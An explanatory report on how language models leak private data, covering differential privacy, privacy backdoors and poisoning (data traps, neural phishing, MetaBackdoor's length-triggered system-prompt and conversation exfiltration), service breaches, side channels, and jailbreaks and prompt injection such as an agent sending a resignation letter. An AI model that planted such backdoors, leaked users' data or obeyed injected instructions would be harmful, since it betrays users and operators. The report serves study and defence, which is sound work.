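Repetition increases memorisation, so developers can remove duplicates from the training data. This is relatively cheap, but removing only whole duplicate documents may not help much. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of Pythia trained with and without such duplicates. Removing them cut the estimated number of extractable sequences by only about 5% for the models with 1.4 billion weights, and made almost no difference for those with 6.9 billion. The share of output that was memorised rose slightly. Removing duplicate documents can also miss a phone number that appears on several otherwise different pages.

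Developers can also block memorised text in a model's output. Google's filter against copying stopped some of Ahmed and colleagues' early runs on Gemini, but they found ways around it. A filter that blocks every match will also block legitimate quotations, and one that requires an exact match will miss a copy with a few words changed. To block private details by matching them, the operator needs a list of those details, which is itself a security risk. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter.

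Unlearning is an attempt to change a model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain text. The surest method is to retrain from scratch without that text, but this is too expensive to do every time someone asks a developer to delete their data. Cheaper methods train the existing model to give the text a lower probability. The developer has to know which text to remove, and too much of this training can damage the model's related knowledge.

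It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has erased the text or just hidden it, as post-training did in ChatGPT. A useful check would be to fine-tune the model on harmless text afterwards, as Liu and colleagues did with Murakami's novels, and see whether the unlearned text returns.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, so the developer doesn't need to know which records are sensitive. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

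Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets, in both directions. A small ε means the result would be almost as likely without the record. The term δ allows a small failure of this guarantee, and developers set it close to zero.

Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain letter was in the training data. Ignoring δ, the table shows the most confident the attacker could become by studying the model, whatever attack they use.

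| ε | Largest change in the odds (e^ε) | Highest justified confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

These are worst-case limits, and real attacks may achieve much less. But with an ε of 8, the guarantee alone offers little reassurance.

The usual training method makes two changes to each adjustment of the weights. It limits the size of every example's gradient gᵢ to some maximum C, so that no example can have an unusually large influence. It then adds random noise before averaging over the batch of B examples:

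g = (1/B) × (Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise)

The noise hides the contribution of any single example, but also some of what the model should learn. Larger batches reduce the damage but require more computing power.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion weights that it had pretrained from scratch with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with 50-token pieces of the training data. But it said the model was only about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier.

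VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. If someone's address appears in five sequences, the limit on ε for all five together rises to 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000. Developers who use differential privacy therefore still need to remove repeated personal details. The guarantee also doesn't cover private records later used to fine-tune the model, unless that training uses differential privacy too.

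## Can a backdoor be used to steal private data?

Researchers have used backdoors to steal private data in experiments. Someone who publishes a tampered model can make it leak the data that other people later use to fine-tune it, or their conversations with it. An attacker who cannot change the weights can sometimes get a similar result by planting text in the training data.

Suppose a clinic downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on letters to patients, and puts it on its website as an assistant. An ordinary model might memorise parts of a few letters and occasionally reproduce them. If an attacker has tampered with the base model, the clinic's fine-tuning can make the leak much worse.

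Researchers call many of these attacks "privacy backdoors". They use the term loosely, because in some cases the victim's training data, rather than a trigger in a user's message, activates the hidden mechanism.

### Weights that store a training example

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered some of a model's neurons so that each could store part or all of a fine-tuning example. They call such a neuron a data trap. In the simplest version, the neuron multiplies its input x by its weights w, adds a number b, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

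h = max(0, w · x + b)

The attacker chooses w and b so that very few inputs produce a positive output. When one such input x̂ arrives during fine-tuning, the training program adjusts the neuron:

w′ = w − ηg x̂

b′ = b − ηg

Here η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The attacker published the original w and b, so if she can read the new values, she can calculate the input:

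x̂ = (w′ − w) / (b′ − b)

For example, if the input is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and ηg is 10, the three weights fall by 2, 5 and 9, and b falls by 10. Dividing the change in each weight by the change in b recovers the input.

Fine-tuning usually continues for thousands of steps, which could overwrite the stored example. Feng and Tramèr therefore made the first adjustment so large that the neuron outputs zero for every later input. Training doesn't change a neuron while its output is zero, so the example stays in the weights. This works properly only if the model misclassifies the captured example. With C possible labels, the chance of misclassification is about 1 − 1/C, or 98% for 50 labels.

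The researchers recovered dozens of training examples from an image classifier and from BERT, an older language model that people mostly fine-tune to classify text. The recovered text included near-exact copies of some questions they had used to fine-tune BERT. But the number of traps limits how much the attack can capture, so it yields only a sample of the training data.

The attack on BERT also requires the fine-tuned weights, which the attacker can get only if the victim publishes them or someone steals them. The traps lowered the models' accuracy. A trap that fails to close can ruin the model, and the victim would probably notice that. Feng and Tramèr did not test LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

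### A base model that makes membership inference easier

An attacker who can only query the finished model may still be able to use membership inference to check whether particular records were in the fine-tuning data. In another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) showed how to prepare a base model to make this easier.

The attacker lists records that the victim might use for fine-tuning, and trains the base model to memorise them all before publishing it. Fine-tuning reinforces the model's memory of any listed records that are in the victim's data, while its memory of the others tends to fade. The attacker can then tell which records the victim used from the model's loss on each one, provided that the victim's service returns the probabilities the model gives to each token.

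The main experiment used GPT-Neo with 125 million weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text to which they had added ten copies of each of 1,000 records from a dataset of personal information. They set the test for detecting these records so that it wrongly flagged 1% of absent records as present. The test correctly identified 4.9% of the records that were present when the base model was ordinary, and 87.4% when it was poisoned.

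Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,000 records, half of which are in the victim's data. At these rates she would correctly identify about 25 of them with the ordinary model and 437 with the poisoned one, with about five false alarms in each case. The victim would have little reason to suspect anything, because the two fine-tuned models had the same average loss on ordinary text.

The poisoning also exposed records that were not on the attacker's list, with a detection rate of 66.4%. A test on a medical model used invented patients with rare diseases, and poisoning raised the detection rate from 2.4% to 93.3%.

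These rates may be lower for records that appear only once, since the main test used ten copies of each. The rates also depend on how the victim fine-tunes the model. With LoRA, poisoning raised the detection rate from 2.0% to 32.6%. With LoRA on a base model compressed to 4 bits, it raised the rate only from 1.6% to 4.9%.

### Planted text that teaches a model to memorise secrets

*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called "neural phishing". The attacker can only add a few dozen ordinary-looking sentences to the training data and later send messages to the finished model. She cannot alter the weights and has no list of private records.

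The planted sentences imitate text that might contain a secret, such as an invented person's short biography followed by an invented account number. Training on these sentences seems to teach the model to memorise whatever number follows such text. If a company later fine-tunes the model on emails that contain an employee's real number, the model is more likely to memorise it. The attacker then writes the beginning of a similar text and lets the model complete it.

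Panda and colleagues tested Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights, in most cases fine-tuning them on emails from the energy company Enron. The secret was usually a 12-digit number that appeared twice in the data. The chance of guessing such a number is one in a trillion. The model never produced the whole number without planted sentences, but with 50 of them it did so in about 10% of tests, even though these random sentences had nothing in common with the text around the secret.

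The success rate reached 80% when the attacker knew more about the kind of text surrounding the secret and the secret appeared more than once. A second copy added about 20 percentage points. Larger models also leaked more. The attack therefore removes some of the protection that rarity normally gives personal data.

Some of the assumptions favoured the attacker. She could try to extract the secret after every training step, whereas a real attacker would have to wait for the company to release the model. In most tests she also knew the exact text before the secret, but this may not matter much, because success increased when the researchers randomly altered that text and took the most common answer. Removing duplicates from the training data did not stop the attack, since an attacker can word each planted sentence differently.

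### A base model that repeats its fine-tuning data

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, recovered far more of the victim's data. Their attacker controls the base model's post-training and trains the model to repeat users' questions from its training data when given a secret instruction, then publishes it. After a victim fine-tunes the model on new questions, the same instruction makes it repeat the new questions instead.

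The attack exploits a common setting in fine-tuning software. A chat model only needs to learn to answer questions, but several popular programs also train it to predict them. The model therefore memorises some of the questions, although it would not normally output them. Developers can calculate the loss only on the answers, which should weaken the attack considerably.

The researchers tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. They recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word without knowing anything about the victim's dataset, and up to 94.9% when they knew the first word of every question. Not all of this is due to the backdoor. With the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the instruction recovered 39.6% of the questions from the backdoored model and 9.1% from a model without the backdoor.

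The attacker only needs to send messages, but she needs to send many. The researchers collected 2,000 answers for each opening word they tried, or up to 100,000 answers for 50 words. A limit on requests per user could make the attack slow or conspicuous.

Merging models creates a similar risk. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a published model that leaks private data from other models after a user merges it with them.

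### MetaBackdoor

A backdoor can also leak the data people give a model while they use it. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors triggered by the length of the input. The attacker contributes poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data and has no access to the weights. In text classification tests, 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91.4%.

A language model can detect an input's length because its calculations include each token's position, which is needed to represent word order. To test whether the backdoor relied on these positions, the researchers tripled the distance between the recorded positions of neighbouring tokens in short inputs, without changing the text. The share of these inputs that received the attacker's chosen label rose from 24.2%, the rate at which that label would occur anyway, to 100%.

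One attack made a model disclose the operator's system prompt, which may contain confidential instructions. The researchers set the threshold at 64 tokens and tested the model with system prompts it had never seen in training. It disclosed the exact prompt in 15% of tests at 60 tokens and in all tests at 67. The model had therefore learned to copy whatever system prompt it was given. After the researchers retrained it to sort news articles by topic, the attack still worked about 40% of the time.

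The other attack needs no action from the attacker after the poisoning. An ordinary conversation eventually grows past the threshold, and the model then writes a command to email it to an outside address. The table shows the results of a simulation.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Email command containing the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% |
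| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75.0% |

The last figure is 24 successes in 32 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 87%. A trial counted as a success if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, so the test does not show that the model could copy a long conversation in full. The researchers call this scenario a proof of concept rather than a reliable way to steal data. They did not assume that the software would carry out every command the model wrote.

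Existing detection methods mostly missed these backdoors, but Wen, Russinovich and colleagues point out that a tester who knows about the risk can compare the model's behaviour on inputs with similar meanings but different lengths.

### The attacks compared

These attacks recover different things, so the results in the last column are not comparable.

| Study | What the attacker does beforehand | What she needs afterwards | Models | Result |
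|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr | Alters the base model's weights | The fine-tuned weights | BERT and an image classifier | Dozens of training examples |
| Wen, Marchyok and colleagues | Trains the base model on suspected records | Queries that return probabilities | Up to 2.7 billion weights | 87.4% of records identified in the main test |
| Panda and colleagues | Plants tens of sentences in the training data | Ordinary queries | 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights | 12-digit number recovered in 10–80% of tests |
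| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | Controls the base model's post-training | Many ordinary queries | 3 to 32 billion weights | Up to 76.3% of questions, or 94.9% in ideal conditions |
| Wen, Russinovich and colleagues | Poisons fine-tuning data | Queries for the system prompt; an email tool for the conversation | Up to 12 billion weights in the classification tests | System prompts in all tests at 67 tokens; conversations in 75% of trials at 700 tokens or more |

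### Which protections have researchers tested?

Researchers have tested differential privacy more directly than the other main protections. It limits how much each record can influence the model, even if an attacker chose the starting weights, but a loose limit gives little protection. Feng and Tramèr fine-tuned tampered image classifiers with differential privacy and found that an attacker could learn almost as much about whether a record was in the fine-tuning data as the theory allows.

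Developers often accept a large ε, meaning a weak guarantee, because they expect real attacks to fall well short of the worst case. That expectation may be wrong if someone has tampered with the base model. Feng and Tramèr conclude that ε values above 8, which at least one real system has used, are unsafe if the developer does not trust the model's publisher.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the leakage of fine-tuning questions but often made the model substantially worse at its intended task. Fine-tuning for longer could increase the leakage, although one might hope it would erase the backdoor. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) report that differential privacy stopped one of their attacks but not another. That claim needs careful checking, because a strong enough differential privacy guarantee would limit every attack on a single record.

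Limits on outgoing tool calls would help against the email attack. An operator could allow email only to approved addresses, or ask a person to confirm each message. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues discuss confirmation but do not test it. These limits would not help against the other attacks in the table, which expose private data through the model's answers, probabilities or weights.

A reliable record of where a model came from would make it harder to pass off a tampered copy as the original. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues recommend that developers publish a checksum, or fingerprint, of each model file, but they did not test this protection. A checksum cannot help if the original publisher is the attacker, as in Zhang, Sun and colleagues' scenario, or if an honest publisher trained the model on poisoned text.

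## How do conversations leak from a deployed service?

Conversations can leak from a service even if its model has no backdoor and has memorised nothing. The service stores them in databases, sends them over networks and often passes them to other companies. Each of these steps has exposed private conversations.

### A software fault at ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The cause was a bug in an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch user data from a cache, a fast temporary store.

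The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache, and each connection returned answers in the order of the requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the answer, the answer stayed in the connection and could go to the next request. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and caused an error, but when the type matched, one user saw another's data. At 1 a.m. that day, OpenAI had made a change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

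The bug may also have exposed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believes that very few of these details reached anyone, because another subscriber had to open a particular email or account page at the wrong time. The company fixed the bug and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it.

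### Databases left open

In other cases, a company left its stored conversations where anyone on the internet could read them.

| Service | Found | What was exposed | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer | January 2025 | Over a million log lines, including chat histories and secret keys | Secured the database promptly |
| Chat & Ask AI, an app by the Turkish company Codeway | January 2026 | About 300 million messages from more than 25 million users | Fixed the fault within hours; did not answer a request for comment |
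| 302.ai, a Hong Kong service that resells access to many models | August 2026 | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | Closed the store about a month later; did not answer the researchers |

The security company Wiz found the DeepSeek database, which had no authentication, according to Security Affairs. Each log line records one event, so the number of lines does not show how many people the leak affected.

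The chatbot app Chat & Ask AI had a faulty setting in Firebase, a Google platform for building apps. The setting let almost anyone register as an authenticated user and read the stored messages, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. The researcher who found the fault, known only as Harry, reported extracting a sample of about a million messages from 60,000 users, some of whom had asked about suicide. Codeway, the app's developer, did not respond to questions for Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*.

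Chat & Ask AI passes its users' messages to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini but keeps its own copy, so the security of those services did not protect it. Xakep's *Приватные чаты пользователей приложения Chat & Ask AI попали в открытый доступ* (2026) reports that Harry also scanned 200 other iPhone apps and found the same fault in 103. The sample may not be representative, but the fault is evidently common.

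The files at 302.ai came from both business customers and private users. They included home addresses, documents and the logs of a company's customer-support bot, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. Cybernews' researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied the files. According to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, nobody has said how long the store had been open before the researchers found it.

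### Conversations that users published or pasted

ChatGPT users can create a link to a conversation and send it to someone. In 2025, a checkbox also let them make the shared conversation visible to search engines. The magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such conversations on Google, according to The Washington Times (2025), though there may have been more.

On 31 July 2025, OpenAI removed the option that let search engines list shared chats. In a statement quoted by Search Engine Land, it called the feature a short-lived experiment that had made it too easy to share things by accident. No software had failed, since users had to share a chat and then tick a box. But someone who wants to send a link to one friend may not realise that ticking the box lets strangers find the chat. Removing the option did not immediately undo the exposure. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on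 Google anymore* points out that a conversation may stay in search results for a while after its shared link is deleted.

Employees can also disclose secrets by using a chatbot for work. Samsung staff, for example, pasted confidential semiconductor source code into ChatGPT while debugging it, according to SC Media's *Leaky chatbots*. An employer's contract may restrict what a chatbot company does with the employer's data, but it does not cover employees' personal accounts. A study by the security firm Harmonic found that 45.4% of sensitive submissions to AI apps came from personal accounts, according to TechRadar's *I’m a cybersecurity professional*. Harmonic sells protection against this problem, so the figure warrants some caution.

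### Breaches at the companies that run the models

The most serious case of 2026 was probably a set of breaches at inference providers, which run models on their own computers for other businesses. Chat & Ask AI exposed more people, but there is evidence that attackers in the provider breaches took customers' prompts and used the secrets in them.

Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported breaches at three providers. The security company Dragos found them by planting unique web links and fake keys for Amazon cloud accounts in nearly two million prompts, which its researchers sent between July and November. No legitimate system had any reason to use those keys, so each use showed that someone had obtained the prompt containing the key.

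In the worst case, attackers stole a couple of hundred keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. They almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, but the number of people affected is unknown. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that none of the three providers knew of its breach until the researchers reported it. More providers may have been breached, because this method cannot detect a thief who never tries the bait keys.

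OpenRouter is an aggregator that gives customers access to many inference providers through one account. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) said that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter's own systems. OpenRouter removed three providers and notified customers who might be affected. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the three as Together AI, Phala and Novita, though OpenRouter had not confirmed the names by 1 December.

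The three companies gave different explanations. Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that an outsider had used it to download stored prompts from June and July. Phala said that an attacker had broken into a server that was processing requests. Novita said that a routing error had sent some customers' requests to the Chinese developer MiniMax between May and November.

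Dragos also found that some resellers in an inference marketplace could read and keep prompts just by turning on ordinary logging.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper can learn something about a conversation without breaking into any of these companies. Encryption hides the words, but it does not necessarily hide how much data the service sends or when. These clues are called side channels.

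The problem arises from the way chat services display their replies:

1. The model produces a reply one token at a time, and the service sends each token as soon as it is ready.
2. Encryption adds a fixed amount of data to each message, so a longer token still makes a longer message.
3. An eavesdropper subtracts the fixed amount and obtains the length of every token.

Suppose a reply is "You should see a doctor", and each word is one token that includes the space before it. The token lengths are 3, 7, 4, 2 and 7 characters. "You should get a lawyer" has the same lengths, so an eavesdropper needs other evidence to choose between them.

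Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained language models to make that choice. Chat assistants often use the same phrases, especially at the start of a reply, and each sentence gives clues about the next. The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of the assistant's replies and identified the topic of 55%. A reconstruction counted as accurate if its meaning was close enough to the original's, even if some words differed. The attack recovers only the assistant's side of the conversation, but a reply often makes the question obvious.

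Services can prevent this by sending several tokens together or by adding padding, which is extra data that disguises each token's length. OpenAI and the network company Cloudflare added padding after the researchers contacted them.

Even when tokens are grouped, the sizes and timing of messages can reveal whether a conversation is about a chosen topic. Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed this in *Whisper Leak* by training classifiers to distinguish 100 versions of a question about money laundering from more than 11,000 unrelated questions. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) gives a success rate above 98% for models from six companies, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Microsoft. The eavesdropper could be an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

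That figure combines the share of target conversations the classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are real, so it is not the share of conversations classified correctly. In a more realistic simulation, one conversation in every 10,000 was about money laundering. For many models, the classifier could be set to raise no false alarms, but it then missed at least half of the target conversations. Such a classifier would still be useful to a government looking for people to investigate. The experiment covered only one topic, and a broader or less distinctive one might be harder to detect.

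OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text of varying length to the data they send. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, grouped tokens and dummy messages, and found that each made the attack less accurate but none stopped it completely. Padding does not hide the timing of the data, and an eavesdropper can take many measurements from a long reply.

### What a shared cache reveals

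Caches can also leak information through timing. When a model reads a prompt, the service can save the model's intermediate calculations. If another prompt begins with the same text, the service reuses them and the reply starts sooner. Reusing them saves money because many requests begin with the same long system prompt.

If customers share the cache, one of them can send a guess at another's prompt and measure the delay. A fast reply suggests that someone recently sent the same text. The guess has to match from the first word, and the service usually deletes the saved calculations after a short time. The attacker's own request also goes into the cache, so she can't simply repeat a guess to get a clearer measurement. Checking whether someone had used a known document could be feasible, but reading an unknown letter this way would be impractical.

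In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services. They compared many response times for repeated and new prompts, because a single fast reply could be due to chance. They detected caching at eight services, and seven of these, including OpenAI, shared the cache between customers. Several providers changed their systems after the researchers reported the findings to them. The simplest fix is to give each customer a separate cache, which still saves time on that customer's repeated prompts.

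### Personal traits in ordinary text

A leaked conversation can identify someone who never gave their name. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked language models to infer personal traits from Reddit comments. In one example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, which suggests that they live in Melbourne, a city associated with this unusual traffic manoeuvre.

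The test used 520 real profiles and eight traits, including age, income, occupation and location. GPT-4's first guess was correct about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was correct about 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that using the model cost about a hundredth as much as using human investigators.

The test counted only traits that human readers could infer with some confidence from the same profiles, and it treated the readers' answers as correct. These rates therefore do not mean that GPT-4 could correctly profile 85% of all Reddit users, since someone who writes only about chess openings might reveal almost nothing.

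In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on 18 models using 300 invented profiles. They reached the same general conclusions, this time with known answers. However, some researchers worked on both studies, and a language model wrote the invented comments, perhaps with more obvious clues than people leave.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used models to match accounts that belonged to the same person. In their best result, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. Deleting names from a chat log is therefore weak protection, because other clues, such as a remark about traffic, can still identify the user and are harder to remove.

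### When an assistant tells the wrong person

An assistant can also wrongly disclose information that it is allowed to access. In the example of the employee with cancer, the office assistant needed access to his manager's email but should not have revealed its contents to a colleague. Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on who the information is about, who receives it and for what purpose, an idea that philosophers and computer scientists call contextual integrity.

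*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an assistant shares only the personal facts that are appropriate to a task. Each invented user has more than 100 such facts stored in the assistant's memory. The assistant then writes messages for different purposes, each of which requires some facts and makes others inappropriate. For instance, a message to an employer about sick leave might need the dates of an absence but not details of the user's debts.

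The worst models inappropriately disclosed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld. GPT-5 did much better on a single task, with a rate of 0.1%, but its disclosures added up. After 40 tasks it had disclosed 9.6% of these facts at least once, and after five attempts at each task the figure was 25.1%. If every task carried the same independent risk of 0.1%, the chance of disclosure over 40 tasks would be

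1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%

The measured rate was more than twice as high, so some tasks were probably much riskier than others. A test with only a few tasks would have made GPT-5 look safer than it was.

Instructions to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because models tended to share either everything or nothing. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in 200 tasks that required several agents to work together. Even with explicit instructions not to disclose certain information, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of it and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%. Nobody in these tests had planted instructions to steal the data. Newer models have replaced both models, and the people in the tests were invented, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants. But the 2024 question of whether a model can judge what it may pass on, and to whom, was still open in late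 2025.

### What do retention rules and local models change?

Some providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to routinely store prompts and replies after processing them. If a provider keeps the promise, an open database or a later break-in exposes much less. Zero retention does not protect a prompt while the model is processing it. At two of the three breached providers, some of the prompts attackers took had been marked for zero retention.

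Customers also struggle to check whether a provider keeps its promise. Dragos found that systems at MiniMax, a Chinese laboratory, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. MiniMax later said that its security software had extracted links from some requests, logged them and automatically visited some of them. The company said it had found no sign of prompts or replies reaching outsiders. An opened link shows that the system used part of the prompt for something besides answering, though it doesn't prove that a person read the prompt. OpenRouter withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (particular models at particular providers), some only as a precaution.

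The separate setting for turning off training excludes providers that train models on customers' data, but not those that only store it. A request sent through an aggregator may pass through several companies, each of which can read all of it. Dragos advises customers to choose providers directly and avoid reseller marketplaces. Keeping passwords and keys out of prompts limits the damage if a provider still fails to protect the data.

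Some governments tell their staff not to give any sensitive information to outside services. Guidelines from Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, bar staff from giving generative AI confidential or personal information, but allow some use of closed models on government premises after a security check.

Running an open-weight model locally keeps prompts off other companies' servers. If the user works on the same machine, it also removes the network traffic that an eavesdropper could measure. Free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp can do this, though Ollama also has a cloud mode that sends prompts elsewhere. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's self-hosting list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks most teams will find the effort worthwhile only for their most sensitive work.

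A local model can still contain a backdoor or reveal information to an employee who shouldn't see it, and it may be less capable than a commercial one. A company that runs its own model also has to protect its logs. If it leaves them in an open database, as DeepSeek did, it can expose its users.

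## Why can text that a model reads change what it does?

A language model continues whatever text it receives, and that text can contain instructions from people who have no right to give them. Jailbreaks and prompt injection both exploit this weakness. A company that runs a model on its own machines and keeps its logs private can still lose data because of an instruction in an email.

### One sequence of tokens

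Suppose s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is a web page that the software has fetched. The software joins them end to end, and the model with weights θ calculates

p(next token) = f(s ⊕ u ⊕ d; θ)

The software puts markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and the model learned what they mean from examples in post-training. As a result, a sentence in the system prompt usually has more influence than one in a web page, but no step in the model's calculation checks whether whoever wrote a sentence is allowed to give instructions.

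Databases have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the form's contents, so the database never treats the contents as a command.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned against expecting the defence against SQL injection to work for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), NCSC technical director David C writes that a database handles data and instructions differently, so a defence can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token, without making that distinction. The article gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. If the applicant has hidden a line in the CV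 telling the model to approve it, the model may do so.

### Is this the price of learning from context?

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that the weakness comes from the same ability that makes language models useful. A model can learn a task from its prompt. Given a few English sentences with their French translations, it will translate the next one, although its weights have not changed. Millière's argument has four steps:

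1. In small experimental models, learning from a prompt seems to work like gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The difference is that its effects are temporary.
2. Fine-tuning a model on as few as 100 harmful questions and answers can undo its training to refuse.
3. If a prompt acts like temporary fine-tuning, a suitable prompt should be able to do the same.
4. Safety training changes what a model does by default but does not erase its other abilities, so the prompt can bring them back.

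He concludes that the weakness is inherently hard to remove without severely damaging the model's abilities, and that existing safety techniques cannot avoid this trade-off. He also expects longer inputs to help attackers, because they leave more room for this temporary learning.

The argument works best for jailbreaks that give the model examples to imitate. For those that only give instructions, Millière offers a hypothesis, and he acknowledges that results from small models on simple tasks may not apply to large ones. The argument also fits jailbreaks better than prompt injection. A model may not have been trained to refuse to send emails, for example, and an injected instruction to send one is a problem because of who it comes from.

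Learning from a text also does not require obeying every sentence in it. A translator can stay seated while translating a letter that orders the reader to leave the room. How far a neural network can separate the two abilities has to be tested, and recent experiments cast some doubt on the trade-off that Millière describes. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker. The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of that attacker's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities. The result suggests that resistance may reduce a model's other abilities less than Millière expected, but OpenAI was testing its own model, and some prompts may still work.

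### Jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks put a forbidden request inside a story or a role in which the usual rules seem not to apply. Others use a rare language or a code, approach the subject gradually over several messages, or add text that an automated search found effective.

These methods work partly because refusal training can cover only a sample of possible harmful requests. Developers also train the model to be helpful, which can conflict with training it to refuse. A harmful request in an unusual form may look more like the requests the model learned to help with than like those it learned to refuse.

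Published defences have done badly against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted their methods to each one. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a jailbreak defence that adds optimised protective text to the prompt. They succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, another jailbreak defence, which trains the model on harmful examples.

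Newer commercial models resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a fixed set of jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes the test more convincing. But OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so the comparison favours the new one. OpenAI tested the model without the separate classifiers that screen requests in its public service, so a jailbreak that works in these tests might fail in the public service.

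### From a web page to an unwanted tool call

In indirect prompt injection, the instructions come from a third party, whereas in direct injection the user types instructions that conflict with the operator's. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant when a bakery opens on Sunday. The assistant can open web pages and add events to her calendar.

1. The model writes a command to open the bakery's page. The software fetches the page and adds its text to the model's input.
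2. The page gives the opening hours. It also contains a sentence asking AI assistants to put the bakery's anniversary party in the reader's calendar.
3. The model predicts what comes next. In its training, a request for a calendar event was often followed by a command to create one, so the sentence makes such a command more likely.
4. If the model writes the command, the software carries it out. The command has the same format as one the user wanted, and nothing in it shows which sentence prompted it.
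5. The model tells the user that the bakery opens at eight. It may not mention the party.

An unwanted calendar entry is harmless, but the same steps could make a model send an email or a payment. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which an automated attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user then asked the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email during the task and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead.

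Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, because a program with certain powers uses them for someone who lacks them. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs a source, which is a way to get text to the model, and a sink, which is an action that can do harm, such as sending data to an outsider. Removing either stops the attack, but an assistant that can neither read outside material nor act on it is of little use.

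### From demonstrations to a product flaw

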